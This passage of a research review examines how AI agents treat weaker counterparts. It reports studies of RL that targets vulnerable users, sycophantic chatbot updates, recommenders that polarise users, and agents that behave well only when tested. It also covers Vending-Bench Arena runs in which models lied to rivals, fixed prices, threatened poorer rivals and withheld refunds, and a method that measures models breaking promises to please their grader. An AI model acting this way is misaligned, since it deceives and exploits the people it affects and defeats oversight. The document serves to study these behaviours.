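*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the four settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. The paper measured the difference between the harm each model did to gameable users and to the others, which is like a slope measured over two levels of user vulnerability.

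Larger models had a smaller gap in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and gap) but a larger one in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). Greater capability therefore did not reliably protect or endanger vulnerable users. Most safety benchmarks failed to predict the gap. Sycophancy scores predicted it well in the advice setting but not in the therapy setting, so a model that passes a test in one situation may still fail in another.

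The training method probably matters too. Williams and colleagues selected the best and worst conversations from a batch of 160, so a rare harmful reply could enter training if it got a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what the model already tends to say. They conclude that this partly protects models that start out behaving safely.

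Companies also train on feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly to earn heart reactions. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts got 28 percent more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much of this training also led the chatbot to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Only about 0.1 percent of messages receive a heart, and people often give one when they are bonding with the chatbot, so much of the signal comes from a small and perhaps unusual group of users.

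OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. These cases show that real developers use this kind of reward and that average user satisfaction can be misleading. Neither company reports whether its model treated vulnerable users differently, so the cases don't confirm the targeting found in simulations.

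### When the agent changes what people want

An agent can also earn better ratings by changing the people who give them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a program that recommends 30 political articles in a row and gets a reward for each click. They assumed, based on social media research, that articles from the opposing side make users more loyal to their own. The program first learned what left-wing users liked, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, and in the second half of the session recommended left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

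The program learned to polarise people in every training run, even though it gained little from it. A simple policy that tried sources at random for a while and then stuck with the most popular one earned a similar number of clicks.

The harm measure fails in such cases if the tester uses the person's later preferences. A polarised user clicks more, so their measured return rises and the harm appears to be negative. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest comparing the program with what the same learning process would have produced if recommendations could not change anyone's preferences. If the two would recommend different things, the program is exploiting its power to change the user. This comparison is easy in a simulation, but with real people the tester would need to know how their preferences would have developed without the program.

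### What a good result can hide

An agent that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only in the test. Training that teaches a model to single out users by their favourite colour could also teach it to single out test partners, if it can recognise them. Williams and colleagues did not try this, but simulated partners do seem to affect behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than with real people, probably because simulated participants respond differently. The simulations made the model look worse than it was with people, but an agent that behaves well only when tested would look better than it is. Testers can reduce the problem by basing simulated partners on real conversations and comparing the results with samples from ordinary use.

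Testers can also read the agent's reasoning, but this check is becoming less reliable as models solve harder problems without writing out the steps. Written reasoning can also mislead. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it reasoned that a man needed methamphetamine to keep his job. The researchers had never trained the reasoning directly, but training on ratings had distorted it. A tester who looked only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of the harm.

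Weaker parties may not notice harm either, so their complaints and ratings are poor evidence. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 233 people, some of whom had an adviser that secretly steered them towards bad choices. In emotional dilemmas, such as conflicts with other people, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with this adviser and 12.8 percent with a neutral one. They found the two advisers about equally helpful, at 86.4 and 87.1 percent respectively. Only 8.1 percent mentioned any sign of a hidden motive, although nobody had asked them about it directly.

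The tester therefore needs information that the weaker party lacks, such as the market price of the bicycle or the error message from the booking tool. Automated detectors can help, but they are less reliable when the customer is vulnerable, which is when they are most needed. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to recognise replies that use a customer's situation against them. When tested on replies from open models, their detector missed 15 to 29 percent of the exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, depending on the weakness, and 8 to 16 percent of those to their non-vulnerable twins. The researchers suggest that replies that comfort a distressed person share many words with replies that exploit the distress.

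## How language-model agents treat weaker counterparts

Language models already bargain on people's behalf, and some are better at it than others. Someone with a weaker model may therefore get worse deals, perhaps without noticing. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in negotiations over people's own belongings.

### A market run by agents

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees joined an office market, each with a $100 budget from the company. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The employees met only at the end, to hand over the goods.

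Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and participants didn't learn which one until they had finished a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

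Since the same people offered the same things in all four markets, Anthropic could compare prices for identical items. Among the 161 items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

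People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. These averages can hide unfair deals, because deals that seem unfair to one party cancel out deals that seem unfair to the other. But people's rankings of their results also suggest they didn't notice. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing both sets of results, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

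Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. So a person with the weaker model probably couldn't have made up the difference by telling it to bargain harder.

Anthropic, which makes both models, calls the project a pilot. The participants were employees who volunteered and were trading with colleagues, and only 52 finished the survey. The market was also designed to be friendly. The gap might be wider if a business tuned its agent to get the most out of customers' agents.

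### Wider gaps in simulated markets

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. The baseline was a set of deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the better bargainers. The researchers then replaced one copy with a weaker model and measured how much the average price changed.

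| Weaker model | Price it paid as buyer | Price it got as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.09% higher | 14.13% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.09% higher | 7.62% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.10% higher | 6.94% lower |

The right-hand column shows the fall in price, averaging 9.5 percent, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a fall in what sellers earn. The fall in profit would be larger. If a seller pays $80 for something and sells it for $90 instead of $100, the price drops by a tenth but the profit drops by half. The averages also depend heavily on a few expensive items. The mean price was about $1.4 million, which must be due to the real estate.

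Some of the losses came from weak agents' own mistakes. Overall, GPT-3.5 went over its user's budget in 6 percent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 12 percent. Other losses look more like exploitation. Some buyers with generous budgets revealed them early, despite instructions to avoid this. Sellers then based their offers on the buyer's budget, even when it was above the list price, and the buyers accepted.

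Models much newer than GPT-3.5 also differ widely in how well they bargain. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in three bargaining games. In one, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, the two sides discuss it, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, kept 83.35 out of 100 on average. In another game, over the price of an object, GPT-4.1 mini did poorly as both buyer and seller, although it scores close to the full GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller and a weak buyer. General ability is therefore only a rough guide to which side of a negotiation needs protection.

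### Advantages that agents fail to use

An agent may also know a lot about its counterpart and gain nothing from that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of the other's top priorities.

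A skilled seller with such a list would concede terms that matter to the buyer in exchange for a higher price. The seller's written reasoning identified the buyer's priorities, but the seller mostly just gave the buyer what it wanted. On a scale where 0 is barely worth accepting and 1 is ideal, telling the seller about the buyer raised the buyer's average result from 0.650 to 0.719 and lowered the seller's from 0.446 to 0.402. Requiring agents to write down what they would give and what they would ask for did not make the deals more efficient.

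The uninformed buyer did well here, but probably because the seller lacked skill, not because it showed restraint. Training sellers to negotiate better could leave such buyers worse off, since ordinary RL can make language models more opportunistic. The main experiments used one open model, Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied how agents divide the gains from a supply contract. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low, and the two sides negotiate a quantity and a payment. Across 9,840 negotiations with models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, a model's developer predicted the division of gains more reliably than its capability tier did. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers got 40 percent of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with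 Alibaba's.

Capability still mattered within a model family. GPT-5.2 kept 64.8 percent of the gains when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini and 52.3 percent when buying from it, an average of about 59 percent.

The leading models of different companies also fared differently against each other. As a seller, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27.3 percent, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9 percent. Because the cross-company matches used only leading models, they show that models of the same tier can differ in bargaining ability, but not that a small model from one company could hold its own against a leading model from another.

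Patience had the biggest influence on how the agents divided the gains. Both agents knew each other's discount factor, and a low factor weakens an agent's position because it loses more by waiting. With factors of 0.9 for the seller and 0.4 for the buyer, perfectly rational bargainers would leave the buyer about 13 percent of the gains. The models left it 40.2 percent. With the factors reversed, the impatient seller would have got about 9 percent under perfectly rational bargaining, but it got about 29 percent.

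The models took much less from a partner in a weak position than theory predicts. Liang and Xu can't tell why. The models may have learned a preference for even splits from human writing, or they may not have worked out how strong their own position was. In the second case, the leniency would probably disappear as models improve.

In 19.2 percent of the least capable models' negotiations, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money, despite instructions to reject such contracts. The rate was 0.6 percent for mid-tier models and zero for the leading ones. To treat very weak agents fairly, a strong agent may therefore need to reject, or at least question, an offer that the other side has plainly miscalculated.

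### When a better deal is exploitation

Nearly all these trades look harmless compared with no deal at all. The owner of the broken bicycle was presumably better off with $38 than with the bicycle, but lost $27 compared with having an agent as capable as the buyer's. If exploitation means gaining from a capability gap at someone else's expense, Haiku's users were exploited whenever the agent on the other side gained from that gap.

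That conclusion is rather harsh on the Opus agents, which may only have bargained competently. *Project Deal* gives no evidence that they bargained harder against Haiku agents. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when it sold to another Opus agent, but those averages cover different sets of items. Even for the same items, a seller that treated all buyers alike would get higher prices from those that argued less.

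An agent acting for someone also has a duty to that person. If an Opus buyer had paid $2.45 extra to spare a Haiku seller, the money would have come from its own user, who hadn't agreed to pay more. For ordinary price gaps, it may be better to give both sides equally good agents, or to have one neutral agent propose the price, than to train each agent to hold back, which would make users pay for a problem they didn't cause.

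The case for restraint is much stronger when an agent lies, exploits someone's emergency or makes someone dependent on it. An agent can serve its user well without doing any of these things. Agents have few occasions to do them in a friendly office market, but they have had many in a series of simulated business contests.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, puts language models in charge of simulated vending machines. In the solo test, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs its business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes it as a test of whether agents can run a business profitably over a very long period. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. According to the news site TechFeed, the models can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know their rivals are AI models,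 but they all use human names, so they don't know which model is which.

Claude Opus 4.6 played a simulated business game against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When GPT-5.2, called Owen in the game, ran out of stock and asked to buy some, Opus 4.6 raised its prices, the business magazine Inc. reports. The website Claude World puts the markups at 22 to 75 percent and quotes the model's reasoning: "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and kept its cheap ones secret, and Futurism adds that it denied this several simulated months later.

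The markups resemble the sale of water to the lost hiker, so how we judge them depends on the baseline. Sending rivals to expensive suppliers is easier to judge, because it left the rivals worse off than if Opus 4.6 had told them nothing.

Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports better behavior from the next model, Opus 4.8, with no deception and no attempts to control a rival through its supplies. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and it raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent after one agreement.

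Opus 4.8 also threatened weaker rivals. When one of them undercut an agreed price, the model warned that it and another agent had far more money in reserve and that the rival would run out first in a price war. Andon Labs treats this as part of price fixing, but Opus 4.8 was also using a power gap, since the threat worked only because the rival was poorer.

Part of the improvement may have come from lower ability. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high from honest ones. An agent that bargains this badly may also miss chances to exploit others.

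Claude Fable 5 then returned to some of the earlier behaviour. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it planned to sell stock to a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship", so that it could dictate his prices. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

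In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its emails that were about coordinating prices was more than twice as high.

### Opus 5 in the Arena

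In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 faced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechFeed gives the final balances in one Arena round as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also holds the record for the solo test, where it had no rivals, with an average of $11,182 over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both mistakenly attach that figure to the competition, which makes it look as if Opus 5 won by mistreating its rivals.

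Across all the Arena runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one. Most of these truces seem to have been agreements about prices. In one example, which Reece (2026) quotes from TechCrunch, all three models were buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

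Breaking a pricing truce is dishonest and takes sales from a rival that trusted the promise. But it also lowers prices for customers, who had no say in the agreement and were its main victims. The number of broken truces therefore measures how far other agents can trust a model, not how it treats the weakest parties.

Customers are the weakest parties in this game, and they can do little if a machine's owner ignores them. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid them $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty. Agents could report one another to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nothing happened. The customers were thus like a weak player in a repeated game who cannot hurt the strong player by defecting.

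### Following orders in a simulation

The models had instructions to make as much money as they could, and their balance was their only score. Some readers of Andon Labs' posts objected that a competent person would play the same way, since bluffing and hard bargaining are normal in business. This objection is fair for the markups on scarce stock, but weaker for lying about refunds, as earlier Claude models did, and for price fixing, which Fable 5 called unethical and illegal before proposing it.

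Other models given the same goal behaved better. According to Sources, GPT-5.5 showed almost none of this conduct and won an Arena round by charging less. Fable 5 finished behind both its rivals, and GPT-5.6 Sol came first despite paying far more in refunds than Opus 5. The instruction to maximise profit therefore doesn't fully explain the conduct, and models could win without exploiting others.

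The simulated setting is a stronger excuse for treating a counterpart badly. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to a customer, reasoning that customers were just part of the simulation. If a model is right that nobody real can be harmed, its conduct is weak evidence of how it would treat a real person. But a model can mistake real use for a simulation, and a model that avoids harming people only when it is sure they are real will sometimes harm real people.

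The models' reasons for behaving well also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, refused to collude on grounds of integrity. When Opus 4.8 rejected an unethical option, it usually seemed to do so to avoid a penalty built into the simulation. In the terms used for ozb's proposal, that is closer to "spare the weak when someone stronger might find out" than to "spare the weak". Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an action rather than on how much harm it does.

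An explicit rule might reduce exploitation. TechRepublic mentions a benchmark of AI managers in which telling models not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. It would be useful to repeat the Arena with an instruction to make money honestly and treat customers fairly. If exploitation then stopped, the main problem would be incomplete instructions, which are much easier to correct than a model's dispositions.

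### What developers say outsiders are owed

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to show decency and care, where appropriate, to people and AI agents who are not its principals, meaning those it works for. The constitution's professional standards include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. Anthropic also cautions Claude to be careful about concluding that a situation isn't real.

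The honesty rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, covers what a model tells the people it works for. When the model messages anyone else on their behalf, rules about legality, harm and professional integrity apply instead. For example, the model may bluff in a game whose rules allow it.

Anthropic's rule on deception is stricter than OpenAI's, yet Claude models have been the main offenders in the Arena. When Fable 5 invented a quote from a rival distributor, it was plainly deceiving a third party for gain. Under OpenAI's rules, the same lie would be a question of professional integrity, which leaves more room for argument.

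Neither document sets a baseline for prices. An agent that charged a desperate rival 75 percent extra, without lying, could argue that it had followed both. So could an agent that paid a weaker agent $38 for a broken bicycle, when a stronger agent selling the same bicycle got $65.

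## Whether good treatment carries over to people and to wider gaps

The customers whose refunds Opus 5 withheld were simulated, and even an agent that paid them promptly might treat real customers badly. Real people may behave differently from the agent's training partners, the agent may become much more capable than it was in training, or it may work where nobody checks or rewards its conduct. Researchers have studied each of these changes, but seldom in agents trained to treat weaker parties well.

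### From simulated partners to people

Some of the best evidence comes from agents that manipulate people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained such agents on simulated people and then tried them on real ones:

1. People play a simple game, and the researchers train a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from what that person has done and experienced so far.
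2. They freeze this network and use RL to train an agent, called the adversary, to steer its choices.
3. New people play the game while the adversary controls what happens to them.

In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, each of which sometimes paid a reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could decide when. It mostly placed the favoured square's rewards where people would find them, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it. The 157 people in the test chose the favoured square 70 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for the simulated people.

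The realism of the simulated people mattered a great deal. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got them to choose the favoured square only 58.1 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no influence.

In a test of attention, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbol and didn't see how people responded. It still raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials.

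In the third game, an investor gets 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can pass any part of them to a trustee. The experimenters triple that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. People played the investor and a trained agent played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues first collected data from 232 people whose trustee repaid at random, then trained two trustees on the same simulated investors, one to maximise its own earnings and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

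The selfish trustee repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and sent back nothing in the last round. With 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random or fair trustee. When the fair trustee played with 155 people, the difference between the players' earnings was significantly smaller than with the other two trustees. Both policies therefore carried over to people. Their training differed only in the reward, which determined whether the agent used its knowledge of people to take from them or to share with them.

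The fair trustee also had to win people's trust. If an investor sends x of their 20 units and the trustee keeps everything, the investor has 20 − x and the trustee has 3x. When x is below 5, the trustee has less than the investor even if it repays nothing, so it can't make their earnings equal. It therefore made large repayments early on to encourage larger investments. But an equal split gives each player 10 + x, so someone who invests less than 10 ends up with less than the 20 units they could have kept.

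Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, found that an agent could also mislead groups. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, they divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted. The team scored only the points it had given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 percent of the time. After that, it used a model of how trust changes to decide when to lie. When it lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the team's most accurate member.

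When the assistant used a neural network trained on human data to model trust, it significantly lowered the scores of 13 teams. With a simpler model based on psychological theory, the drop across 12 teams was not statistically significant. Teams learned to distrust the assistant only after it had done a lot of damage. They found out after every round whether it had been right, feedback that people often don't get in ordinary life.

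Helpful policies have also carried over to people. AssistanceZero reduced the work people had to do to build a house, and people preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the other agents in the soup kitchen. But a poor model of people probably affects helping and exploiting differently. An exploiter with a poor model takes less, as the second trivia assistant seems to have done, while a helper with a poor model may do harm by mistake.

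People may also treat an AI agent differently from a human partner. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a study with five games in which people cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. They expected it to be selfish and defended themselves early, which lost both sides money. An agent trained to reciprocate might mistake this caution for hostility and defect in return. Its training partners should therefore include some that are wary but would cooperate if treated well.

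### Whether more capable models cooperate less

A wider gap gives a strong agent more ways to exploit others, and the problem would be worse if greater capability also made agents less cooperative. Researchers often test this with a public goods game, in which each of four players gets 20 tokens per round and can contribute any of them to a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so contributing one is a net loss of 0.6 for its owner but returns 1.6 to the group. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. A free-rider who keeps everything while the others contribute everything ends with 44, and the others end with 24 each.

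Two 2025 studies, one by Li and Shirado and one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that language models tuned for reasoning free-rode more, according to Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). Li and Shirado call this "calculated greed". A model that works through the payoffs will find that it always earns more in that round by keeping a token than by contributing it, while a model that answers at once may follow the human habit of contributing.

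Teo's own experiment found a much weaker effect. It used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions opened with about the same contribution as smaller ones and settled somewhat lower. At every size, contributions stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, whereas people's contributions fall. Versions tuned to follow instructions settled higher than versions without that tuning, by about 8% of the largest possible contribution. Teo also describes a benchmark by Affonso of 25 models and 38 games, in which cooperation rates varied 48-fold. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine how cooperative a model is.

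In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents decide each round whether to draw on a shared resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent scored a point by drawing when there was enough or by abstaining when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. Groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8 percent. Agents that drew at random with the right probability would have overloaded it in about 26 to 31 percent. The researchers suggest that similar models reason alike and so act at the same time, but say that the comparison between large and small models is not fully controlled.

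These overloads look more like poor coordination than greed, because the agents gained nothing from them. Players also have equal power in both this game and the public goods game, so the results may show how capable agents treat each other, but not how one would treat a much weaker partner.

Evidence from unequal encounters is mixed. In Disempower-Grid, extra power made assistants much more harmful to bystanders under only one of two objectives. Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models singled out vulnerable users more in some settings and less in others. None of the models studied is close in capability to the strongest models of late 2026.

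### Training on small gaps and testing on large ones

A more direct test would be to train agents on small gaps and then test them on wider ones. Suppose the partners in a bargaining game range from one to eight steps below the agent, and the agent trains only with partners up to three steps below it. Researchers then freeze the agent and measure how much it harms partners four to eight steps below it.

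Harm could rise simply because a wider gap leaves more to take, so the researchers need two other agents for comparison. One trains purely on its own reward, which shows how much harm is possible at each gap. The other gets the same training in good treatment as the tested agent, but with the whole ladder of partners, which shows how much of that harm training can prevent. The share of protection that carries over is then:

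protection kept = (harm by selfish agent − harm by tested agent) / (harm by selfish agent − harm by agent trained on all gaps)

Here are some imaginary results, with harm in dollars:

| Gap | Selfish agent | Agent trained on gaps up to 3 | Agent trained on all gaps | Protection kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 steps | 20 | 4 | 2 | 89% |
| 6 steps | 30 | 15 | 3 | 56% |
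| 8 steps | 40 | 32 | 4 | 22% |

This agent would look excellent if tested only on gaps within the training range, but at a gap of eight steps it does almost as much harm as the selfish agent.

The easiest way to widen the gap in ability is to use weaker partners, but in practice the gap will widen mainly because AI systems become stronger. Researchers should therefore also strengthen the agent after training, for example by letting it plan further ahead or reason for longer. If it had spared its partners only because it hadn't found a way to exploit them, it would probably start exploiting them once it was stronger.

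No published study seems to have tested whether good treatment of weaker agents carries over to people or to wider gaps in ability. The closest result is from Strouse and colleagues, who found that agents trained only with experts in a cooking game did badly with untrained partners. Skill at teamwork with equals therefore carried over badly to much weaker partners, but the game did not involve restraint.

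### Caring, reciprocating or pleasing the grader

How an agent behaves without supervision depends on what it learned from being supervised. An agent that treats weak partners well in training may care how they fare, it may expect something in return, or it may be trying to please its grader, the process that scores its behaviour. If the grader rewards good treatment, these motives lead to different behaviour:

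| Agent's motive | Graded, partner can retaliate | Graded, partner can't retaliate | Not graded, partner can retaliate | Not graded, partner can't retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for others | Spares | Spares | Spares | Spares |
| Reciprocity | Spares | Exploits | Spares | Exploits |
| Pleasing the grader | Spares | Spares | Hard to predict | Hard to predict |

Training with partners that can't retaliate can filter out agents that only reciprocate, because those agents exploit such partners and lose reward. But it can't distinguish agents that care about their partners from agents that act to please the grader, because the two behave differently only when they aren't graded, and training can't reward ungraded behaviour.

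*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, presents a way to tell them apart after training. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

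The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved during training that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completing tasks | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

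The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. In 14 other coding tests, models also increasingly followed what they thought the grader wanted as training went on. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention a grader, their effect changed little over training, so the models had not just become more obedient to any authority in their documents.

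Højmark and colleagues used documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. But in an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers expected that more capable models might also recognise that the documents were false.

The result also may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so each result could be right for its own model.

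Neither study looked at how models treat weaker parties, but researchers could adapt the method to test this. In the second-hand bicycle example, one copy of the buyer could learn from documents that its grader rewards profit and its developer wants fair prices, while another copy learns that its grader rewards fair prices and its developer wants profit. If the first copy paid weak sellers $110 on average and the second paid them $140, the buyer's fairness would depend largely on what it believed its grader rewarded. If both paid $140, that would be better evidence of a settled disposition to be fair.

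### Which traits spread in training

Researchers have begun to work out mathematically which traits RL makes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. If w is how strongly training reinforces an attempt at a task, with an average of 1, and z measures a trait in that attempt, then:

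change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The first term covers selection, and is positive if attempts that show more of the trait tend to get more reward. The second covers changes in the trait itself as training passes it on. In an experiment with school maths problems, the researchers removed the second term by training only the later layers of a model and measuring traits in an earlier one. Whether a trait became stronger or weaker was associated with whether it accompanied high or low reward at the start.

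Training can reinforce a trait that accompanies success, even if the trait didn't cause the success. Suppose an agent is polite to weak partners mainly in tasks it finds easy. Training may then make it more polite because it succeeds more often at those tasks, but the trend could reverse if those tasks become hard.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how quickly a behaviour spreads. Let π be the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and L = ln(π/(1 − π)) its log-odds. Let g be how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη a constant for the training method. Then:

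dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π)

Suppose sparing weak partners earns slightly less reward than exploiting them, so g is negative. If g stays constant, the equation implies that an agent that starts by sparing them 99 percent of the time takes about eight times as long to fall to 50 percent as one that starts at 90 percent. Training can reinforce exploitation only when the agent tries it, and the agent that starts at 99 percent rarely does. A strong disposition to spare weak partners before RL therefore protects them for longer, but doesn't prevent the decline. The report also found that a behaviour's frequency before RL helped predict its frequency afterwards, but that RL could change that frequency dramatically.

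### Whether broader training would help

The hopeful argument is that varied training favours general dispositions. Suppose an agent trains on 100 kinds of task that involve weaker parties, and its graders reward good treatment in all of them. A disposition to treat weaker parties well would be reinforced in all 100, so it should grow faster than a rule that works for only one. It might also apply to a kind of task that the agent has never seen.

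There is some evidence that good behavior carries over beyond the situations used in training. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, in realistic situations, and the models improved on a broad range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated this with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in areas outside its training and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a harmful character. The same training had much weaker effects on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough to improve those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

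Pleasing the grader, or reward-seeking, is also a general disposition. If an agent trains on 100 kinds of task that involve a weaker party and 900 that don't, such as solving equations, pleasing the grader earns reward in all 1,000, but concern for the weak does so in only 100. Pleasing the grader also earns more whenever a grader mistakenly rewards a harmful action. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model of training in which diverse enough training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a plausible result of training because it is a simple goal that needs no extra steps of reasoning.

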